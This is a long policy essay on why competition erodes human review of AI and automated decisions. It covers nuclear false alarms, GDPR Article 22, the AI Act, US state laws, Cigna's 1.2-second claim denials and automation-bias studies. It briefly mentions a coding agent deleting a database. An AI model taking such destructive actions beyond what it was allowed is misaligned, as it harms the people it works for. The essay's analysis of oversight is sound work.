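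A person can check a warning against evidence from outside the system that issued it. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. An officer ordered to pass on every warning would have added nothing, like the staff in Critch's example who must retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

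Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could also turn a small mistake into a war. Suppose one country's system mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires, and the other country's system fires back within a second. Several more exchanges could follow before any commander knew about the first. No authority can pause two armies the way the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds in the flash crash of 2010 while prices steadied.

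Because such a war would hurt both countries, they share a reason to keep people involved. The earlier game shows when that reason is strong enough. Suppose a country gains S by being faster than a rival that still reviews, and the rival loses S. Each country that drops review also adds an expected loss of D to both countries from accidental war. If S is greater than D, each country does better by dropping review, whatever the other does. If both drop it, neither is faster, and each has an expected loss of 2D. For example, if S = 2 and D = 1, both drop review and each has an expected loss of 2. If D = 3 instead, both keep it.

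A shared danger is therefore not always enough to preserve human review. Nuclear war is a favourable case because D can be large even when an accident is very unlikely. If a war would do each country 100,000 units of harm on this scale, an added risk of one in 10,000 makes D equal to 10. But S may be large too if a government fears that a first strike would destroy its missiles before it could respond. Submarines that would survive the strike make S smaller because their owner can wait and still retaliate, so they may do more to protect human review than a statement by leaders.

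When S is greater than D, a promise to keep human review depends on each country being able to check that the other is honoring it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a Patriot battery looks much the same with or without human review, and its crew can switch between the two modes. Showing inspectors the software might reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and either country could install a different version after the inspectors left.

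Rivals could still agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near one another, or set up a hotline for reporting malfunctions. These measures might prevent an accident or stop one from spreading, but they wouldn't prove that anyone was reviewing a weapon's decisions. A pledge on nuclear use needs less proof when D is greater than S, because each country then has reason to keep a person involved in the decision even if it suspects the other hasn't done so.

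## What laws requiring human review demand

A government can inspect companies and fine those that stop reviewing their AI delegates' work, which nobody can do to rival armies. A law could therefore set a minimum level of human review that competing companies can't agree on by themselves. The closest existing laws cover decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application or a denied medical treatment. They protect the people affected by these decisions more than the principals who delegate them, so they don't help a wholesaler who loses money on her own delegate's bad quotes or a programmer whose coding agent deletes a database.

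### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, connects the rule with human dignity because the rule keeps a person from becoming a mere object of a machine's decision.

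In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never complains. A company may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

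If no exception applies, a human has to take part before the decision is made. A company that relies on an exception can let the delegate decide alone, but it must let the person affected obtain human intervention on request, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company can't avoid the prohibition by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a manager approves 300 refusals a day without reading them, the decisions still legally count as solely automated.

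### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court called OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but not which details it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

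A German court asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision. The Court of Justice reasoned that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The remaining issue was whether the score significantly affected people. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that a score counts as a decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with someone.

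The judges said the law would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA could avoid the rules on the grounds that the bank made the final decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling still allows credit scores, but a company needs one of the three exceptions to produce them if lenders rely on them this heavily.

According to a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear that a score could be a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks did. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If banks refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score probably counts as a decision, but if they refuse 60, it is uncertain whether it does.

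The ruling comes close to making nominal control a legal concept, because having a human at the end of the process no longer protects a company whose software effectively decides. But a loan officer who usually agrees with the software isn't necessarily careless, and neither is a programmer who approves 97% of an agent's requests. As delegates improve, careful reviewers will agree with them more often, so a court that considers only the rate of agreement will find it harder to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

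### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 is still in force as adopted, but the EU's legislature is considering an amendment. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft by the body that represents the member states, shows the Commission's wording. The new article would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that companies may make such decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies.

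This permits much the same decisions as a prohibition with three exceptions. The bigger change is to the exception for contracts. A bank could nearly always have a clerk decide on a loan, so on a strict reading automation is almost never "necessary". Under the Commission's wording, it wouldn't matter whether a human could have made the decision, so any lender could automate its loan decisions if it offered human intervention afterwards.

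EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal shifts Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states also seem to have had doubts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the fact that the Council's text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. By May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) contained a redrafted Article 22 that again began with the right not to be subject to an automated decision.

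The member states settled their position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A joint draft from two of Parliament's committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The final wording of the exception for contracts is therefore still undecided.

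### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems that help make them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent that it is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
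- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. An employer can't meet this duty by appointing an untrained assistant who has no power to overrule the software.

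These requirements generally do not include an approval step. A trained person who watches the system and can interrupt it may be enough. The main exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Before an organisation acts on such a match, at least two competent people must each confirm it separately. The law can waive this check for police, border and asylum authorities where the check would be disproportionate.

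Some high-risk systems are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and machinery. The rest stand alone and serve sensitive purposes, including hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. A stand-alone system isn't considered high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task that poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. Stock trading and ordinary software development aren't among the listed sensitive purposes.

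Suppose an employer uses software to rank 300 job applicants. Article 14 of the AI Act would be satisfied if a trained recruiter understood the ranking and could depart from it. If the software also rejected 250 of the applicants by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply too, and a person would have to make those decisions unless the employer qualified for one of the article's exceptions.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, because a separate EU law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it. It was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, a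 delay of a year. The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a broad pause, and a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy research group, shows that the Act's general application date didn't change.

The delay may last longer for systems already on the market before the new dates. These generally have to comply only if their makers later change the design significantly, although public authorities face a final deadline. A company that starts using an existing hiring system in November 2027 could compete for years without meeting the full requirements, while a rival that buys a newly designed system a few months later has to meet them.

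### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect in February 2026.

The new rule removes the general prohibition, so a British lender no longer needs consent, a contract or a special law before it lets software refuse a loan. It needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as a legitimate business interest, though one new basis for purposes such as crime prevention doesn't qualify. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. If a delegate turns down an applicant partly because of her medical history, the company still needs her explicit consent or a strong public-interest reason backed by law or a contract.

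The safeguards remain for all significant automated decisions. The company must inform the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask, so Britain has in effect moved human review from before the decision to after it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". When companies judge whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

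### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, but some states have their own rules. California's strictest rule covers health insurance. Since January 2025, an insurer or health plan may not let AI deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

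The Californian rule requires a clinician only for refusals, so insurers can let software approve a scan in seconds. This reserves human review for the decisions that might hurt patients. Insurers have their own reason to prevent wrongful approvals, which cost them money.

California has also adopted broader regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. People can opt out of such decisions, but a business usually doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

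The regulations don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, examine it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses can either have a reviewer who meets these requirements or accept a set of duties to customers. This also gives them a reason to keep a nominal reviewer and claim that the person meets the requirements.

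Colorado passed a wider law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have let people appeal harmful decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with human review of the appeal if technically feasible. It never took effect. In 2025, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law still lets a person request meaningful human review after an adverse decision, but only to the extent commercially reasonable. A firm that finds review expensive may argue that the law doesn't require it, which weakens the rule where competition gives firms the most reason to drop review.

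### A rule with a planned end

Utah is trying something different with medical prescriptions. A state-approved pilot began there on 5 October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report in Becker's Hospital Review that month. It lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The human check loosens as the number of patients grows:

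| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Most laws either require an approval step indefinitely or don't require one. Here the state plans from the start to end the requirement, and the company doesn't have to drop review under pressure from a rival. The early reviews also provide evidence about whether later ones are necessary.

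How much physicians' first reviews can reveal depends on how rare the errors are. If one prescription in 100 is harmful, and physicians recognise every harmful one, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one among the first 100 patients. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, rising to 39% by the 500th patient. Samples of this size suit mild acne, where most mistakes do little harm and patients can stop the treatment. A pilot for drugs with rare but deadly side effects would need far more patients before relaxing physician review.

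### The laws side by side

| Law | Before or after the decision | Who may ask for review | What makes it meaningful | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before, unless an exception applies; then after | Nobody needs to ask, except where an exception applies; then the person affected | Authority and competence to change the decision, using all relevant data | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
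| AI Act, Article 14 | During use; before acting on some biometric matches | Nobody needs to ask | Competence, training and authority, with the ability to override and stop the system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the lower figure for small firms |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | After, in most cases | The person affected | "Meaningful human involvement", which ministers can define further | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
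| California, health insurance | Before a denial, delay or change | Nobody needs to ask | A qualified clinician considers the patient's own case | Administrative fines; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
| California, automated decisions | After, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | The person affected | The reviewer understands the output and can change the decision | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
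| Colorado, from 2027 | After an adverse decision | The person affected | Must be "meaningful", where commercially reasonable | $20,000 per violation |

The timing of review largely determines how much it disadvantages a company against its competitors. A lender that refuses 2,000 applications a month and needs 20 minutes to review each one would need 667 hours to review them all before sending the refusals. If it reviews only when an applicant asks, and 5% do, it needs 33 hours and doesn't delay any first answers. Review on request therefore takes away almost none of the speed advantage S, so companies have less reason to resist it. But the other 1,900 applicants get no human check, including those who didn't know they could ask for one.

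These laws specify the authority, knowledge and information a reviewer must have, which an inspector can check from job descriptions and training records. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could see the dangerous command on the screen and had the power to refuse it, yet most approved it. A regulator could test review more directly by requiring companies to plant known errors among the decisions and report how many their reviewers catch.

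The maximum penalties are large, but whether they deter a company also depends on how likely it is to be fined. A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €40 million under the GDPR and €30 million under the AI Act. Suppose that skipping a required review earns it €2 million a year. Even if any fine were the GDPR maximum, the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the chance of being fined in a given year were above 5%. With a more typical fine of, say, €4 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

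## Whether mandated review holds against competition

A company that skips a required review can expect to lose F, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the earlier game, a principal kept reviewing only if the loss that review prevented, qL, exceeded the speed advantage plus the direct cost, S + c. With a penalty, review survives when:

qL + F > S + c

If F is high enough, every company the law binds will review, and none will be faster than the others. But any of them could still gain S by secretly stopping, so the government has to keep enforcing the rule even when everybody obeys it.

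Take the case in which L is 4 and S + c is 3, and suppose that the fine is 20:

| Share of harm that reviewers stop | Chance of a fine | qL + F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2 + 2 = 4 | The company reviews |
| 50% | 2% | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | It drops review |
| 13.6% | 10% | 0.54 + 2 = 2.54 | It drops review |
| 13.6% | 15% | 0.54 + 3 = 3.54 | It reviews |

In the last row, the company pays 1 for a review that saves it only 0.54. A law with that result would have to be justified by the harm it prevents to outsiders.

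The table also assumes that an inspector can tell careful review from automatic approval. Suppose that a company can instead pay 0.05 for an employee who instantly approves everything, and the inspector accepts this. Compared with no review, careful review leaves the company 1 worse off, while hiring this employee leaves it only 0.05 worse off. Any penalty above 0.05, however large, will therefore make companies hire the employee rather than review carefully.

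### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The best-documented example of review that may have become a formality comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx checked each claim against the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and marked mismatches for refusal. Former employees said doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

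At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. They would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, enough to occupy more than 140 doctors full-time for the two months.

Alan Muney, who helped develop the system, explained that insurers had often found it cheaper to pay a small claim than to review it. Former executives put the cost of processing a refusal at a few hundred dollars. Real review had therefore made small refusals unprofitable, which protected patients even when it caught no errors. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim, which is less than a $200 review of each claim would have cost.

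The documents describe savings rather than a race with rivals, so Cigna seems to have been motivated more by the review cost c than by the speed advantage S. Competition can still spread such a system, since an insurer with lower costs can charge less. Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives told ProPublica that others existed throughout the industry.

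Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and isn't AI or even an algorithm. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He wrote that, if the patients' account is true, the PxDx program refuses the claims, and doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each can't even oversee it. He rejected Cigna's argument that its plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Hilton reports. But he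 found that three of the patients couldn't challenge the use of PxDx because it had not handled their claims.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. When the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, they were still questioning witnesses. The trial was set for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals ProPublica described.

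### Reviewers who take their time

Even reviewers who take their time may not provide the protection that lawmakers expect. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed the reviewer's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence counts against all three approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add somebody who approves everything. Discretion can make results worse, as when American judges overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's advice can lead people to trust the advice more even when it is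 wrong.

Green also thinks these policies are harmful because they make officials feel safe adopting a poor algorithm. When the police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a faulty face match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight of it works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. For a company, this would amount to a licence requirement. However, his survey concerns governments, which don't lose customers to faster rivals, so competition would add to the problems he describes. He cites a more hopeful case, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

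In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether professionals correct a biased AI system. They had 1,411 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany choose between applicants for loans or jobs. One group decided alone, another had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

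Participants followed the biased advice as readily as the fair advice. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair system showed no preference, and those with the biased system tended to favour men. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for curbing that bias between makers and users. In this experiment, telling participants about the system's bias didn't stop it from affecting their choices.

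Participants often departed from the AI's recommendations. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. In later interviews, participants put their employers' interests ahead of their own views of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This kind of bias is hard to see in a single decision, since there may be good reasons to prefer a particular man to a particular woman, but it shows up when someone examines hundreds of decisions together.

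### What European regulators have punished

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber for fully automated decisions about drivers (Cripps, *Uber’s €825 million fine*, 2026). Uber had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed others with low ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber will appeal.

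Such a fine gives large companies a reason to review, but delay and the chance of a successful appeal weaken it. This one came about four years after the conduct ended, and a court may still overturn it. PPC Land notes that an Italian court annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI in 2026, and a court in Luxembourg sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator. If a company discounts future money by 10% a year and expects an even chance of winning its appeal, a fine four years away counts for about a third of its face value.

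Most fines are also far smaller. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) puts the average GDPR fine from 2018 to 2026 at about €2.28 million, though a few enormous fines raise that average. In September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a finance company €492,000 after its software wrongly refused credit to people with good credit scores. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* ranks this fine 253rd of 3,059, so more than nine in ten were smaller. A company that earned €2 million a year by skipping review could pay four such fines a year and still make money.

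The Hamburg fine was for failing to give applicants meaningful information about the refusals, according to datenschutz notizen, not for a lack of review as such. Austria's authority addressed automation more directly when it applied the SCHUFA ruling to the credit agency KSV1870 and found its automated scoring unlawful, PPC Land reports.

Nobody reviewed the decisions in the Uber and Hamburg cases, and a lack of review is much easier to prove than careless review. The Dutch authority argued in a 2025 consultation that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't count as human intervention. The Uber case didn't test this argument because nobody approved Uber's decisions, even as a formality.

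### Rules that companies escape or governments delay

A company might also avoid a mandate by moving work to a place that doesn't have one. Critch's stories predict this, but there is little direct evidence of companies moving to escape human review. Trading in Bund futures moved from London to Eurex over a small cost difference, though no review rule was involved.

Moving also helps a company less when the law applies based on where its customers are. The GDPR covers companies outside the European Union that offer goods or services to people inside it, so an American firm can't escape Article 22 by running its software in Texas. Exporters would be more exposed to foreign competition. If Europe required its wholesalers to review every quote, they could lose Brazilian customers to American rivals that don't have to.

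Work can fall outside a rule without moving abroad. Many American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. State insurance rules generally don't bind these plans, because federal law on employee benefits takes precedence. Cigna relied on the same federal law in its defence, but the judge let unfair competition claims go forward, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). These gaps weaken state mandates, but they aren't evidence that any employer changed its plan to avoid medical review.

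There is better evidence that governments postpone review requirements. The European Union put off the AI Act's oversight duties, and Colorado postponed its law and then narrowed it. It is less clear that competition caused these delays. The European Commission presented its changes partly as a way to make Europe more competitive, but the technical standards that companies needed were also late. When Colorado's governor signed the original law, he had reservations about its effect on the technology industry. Both delays fit the prediction that competition between governments weakens such rules, but the rules may also have been hard to apply.

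One delay can lead to another. If a company hires and trains reviewers for a deadline that the government then moves, it has spent money that its unprepared rivals saved. Fewer companies will prepare for the next deadline, and those that don't can argue that they need more time. Still, governments don't always delay, and Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

### Someone to appeal to

A mandate can be useful even if reviewers catch few errors, because it leaves records and puts a name on each decision. Cigna's spreadsheets listed how many refusals each doctor handled, which helped reporters expose the system. The company has since given the patients' lawyers nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Cigna's promise that a medical director would decide also gave patients grounds to sue. If the law and the plans had let software refuse claims alone, the average of 1.2 seconds that doctors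 spent on each case might not have mattered legally.

A named reviewer protects the public only if the company remains responsible, however. Otherwise the mandate supplies the scapegoat that Green warns about.

American health insurers publish the best figures on appeals, although these cover refusals in general and not only those involving AI. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 results of the largest insurers for non-urgent requests to approve care in advance:

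| Type of plan | Requests refused | Appealed refusals that insurers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, mostly for people over 65 | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans that individuals buy | 18% | 43% |

A reversal doesn't prove the first decision was careless, since the original request may have lacked a document. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal.

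Few refusals are appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* counts 4.1 million refusals that year, of which patients or their doctors appealed 11.5%. They won 80.7% of those appeals, which reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total. If at least 11% of the unappealed refusals were also wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong refusals.

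The result of an appeal can depend on who hears it. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but an independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. In Medicare Advantage, every refusal that an insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to examine the first appeal more closely, which could help explain the 67%.

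Appeals alone put little pressure on a company to review carefully the first time. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Each refusal of the nerve test saves Cigna $135. If an appeal costs $300 to handle and 80% succeed, roughly the share that ProPublica reports for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, each appeal would cost Cigna $408 on average, including the claims it then had to pay. A third of patients would have to appeal before the refusals stopped being profitable.

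### Binding every rival without approving every action

A law can limit harm without requiring a person to approve each action. Few governments have tried such rules on AI delegates, so most of the case for them rests on experience in older industries or on game-theoretic reasoning.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. In the earlier example, a company dropped review because half of its delegate's 8 units of harm fell on outsiders. If it has to repay them in full, it keeps reviewing, unless it finds a cheaper way to prevent the harm. When S + c is 3 and reviewers stop half the harm, review is worthwhile only if the company must repay more than half of the outsiders' loss. Repayment on that scale is realistic for harm that people can see and trace, like the steamboat and mining accidents that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. But someone who doesn't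 appeal a refused $135 claim is unlikely to sue over it, and a bankrupt company can't pay. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability extends strict liability to defective software, but doesn't cover purely financial losses such as those from a refused loan.

A mandatory delay removes the speed advantage of skipping review. If every wholesaler had to wait an hour before sending a quote, then at L = 4 a good reviewer would prevent a loss of 2 at a cost of 1, so companies would choose to review even without the threat of a fine. An inspector can also check a time stamp more easily than a reviewer's attention. Trading halts already impose this kind of delay, and batch auctions would impose much shorter ones. With reviewers who stop only 13.6% of the harm, though, companies would do better to wait out the hour without reviewing, and customers would get no benefit from the delay.

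Caps on the size of actions have the strongest support. American brokers must already apply them, and a working cap would have stopped Knight Capital's runaway orders almost immediately. A cap works even when people are tired or rushed, but a limit on money does little against thousands of small wrongful actions. A limit on volume might do more. One Cigna doctor signed about 60,000 denials in a month. If each doctor could sign only 50 a day, Cigna would have needed 57 doctors to sign as many. They might still not have read the files, but the company would have saved much less by rushing them.

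Audits of random samples measure the results of decisions, however a company makes them. An independent doctor who spent 20 minutes on each of 300 refusals would need 100 hours, the same time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000. If 10% of the sample were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. A large enough sample could also reveal bias like that in the European experiment. Penalties must outweigh the savings from all wrong refusals, including those nobody checks. If auditors examine 1% of refusals and each wrong one saves the insurer $135, the penalty for each wrong refusal they find must exceed $13,500. Audits come too late for a patient who needed urgent treatment, so they suit decisions that a company can correct or compensate for afterwards.

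Utah's prescription pilot moves to weekly samples in its last stage. Some American insurers have "gold card" programmes, which KFF describes as exempting doctors from at least some advance approvals if the insurer has consistently approved their requests, for example 90% of the time. Doctors may become less careful once exempt, and an insurer that never samples their later requests won't find out.
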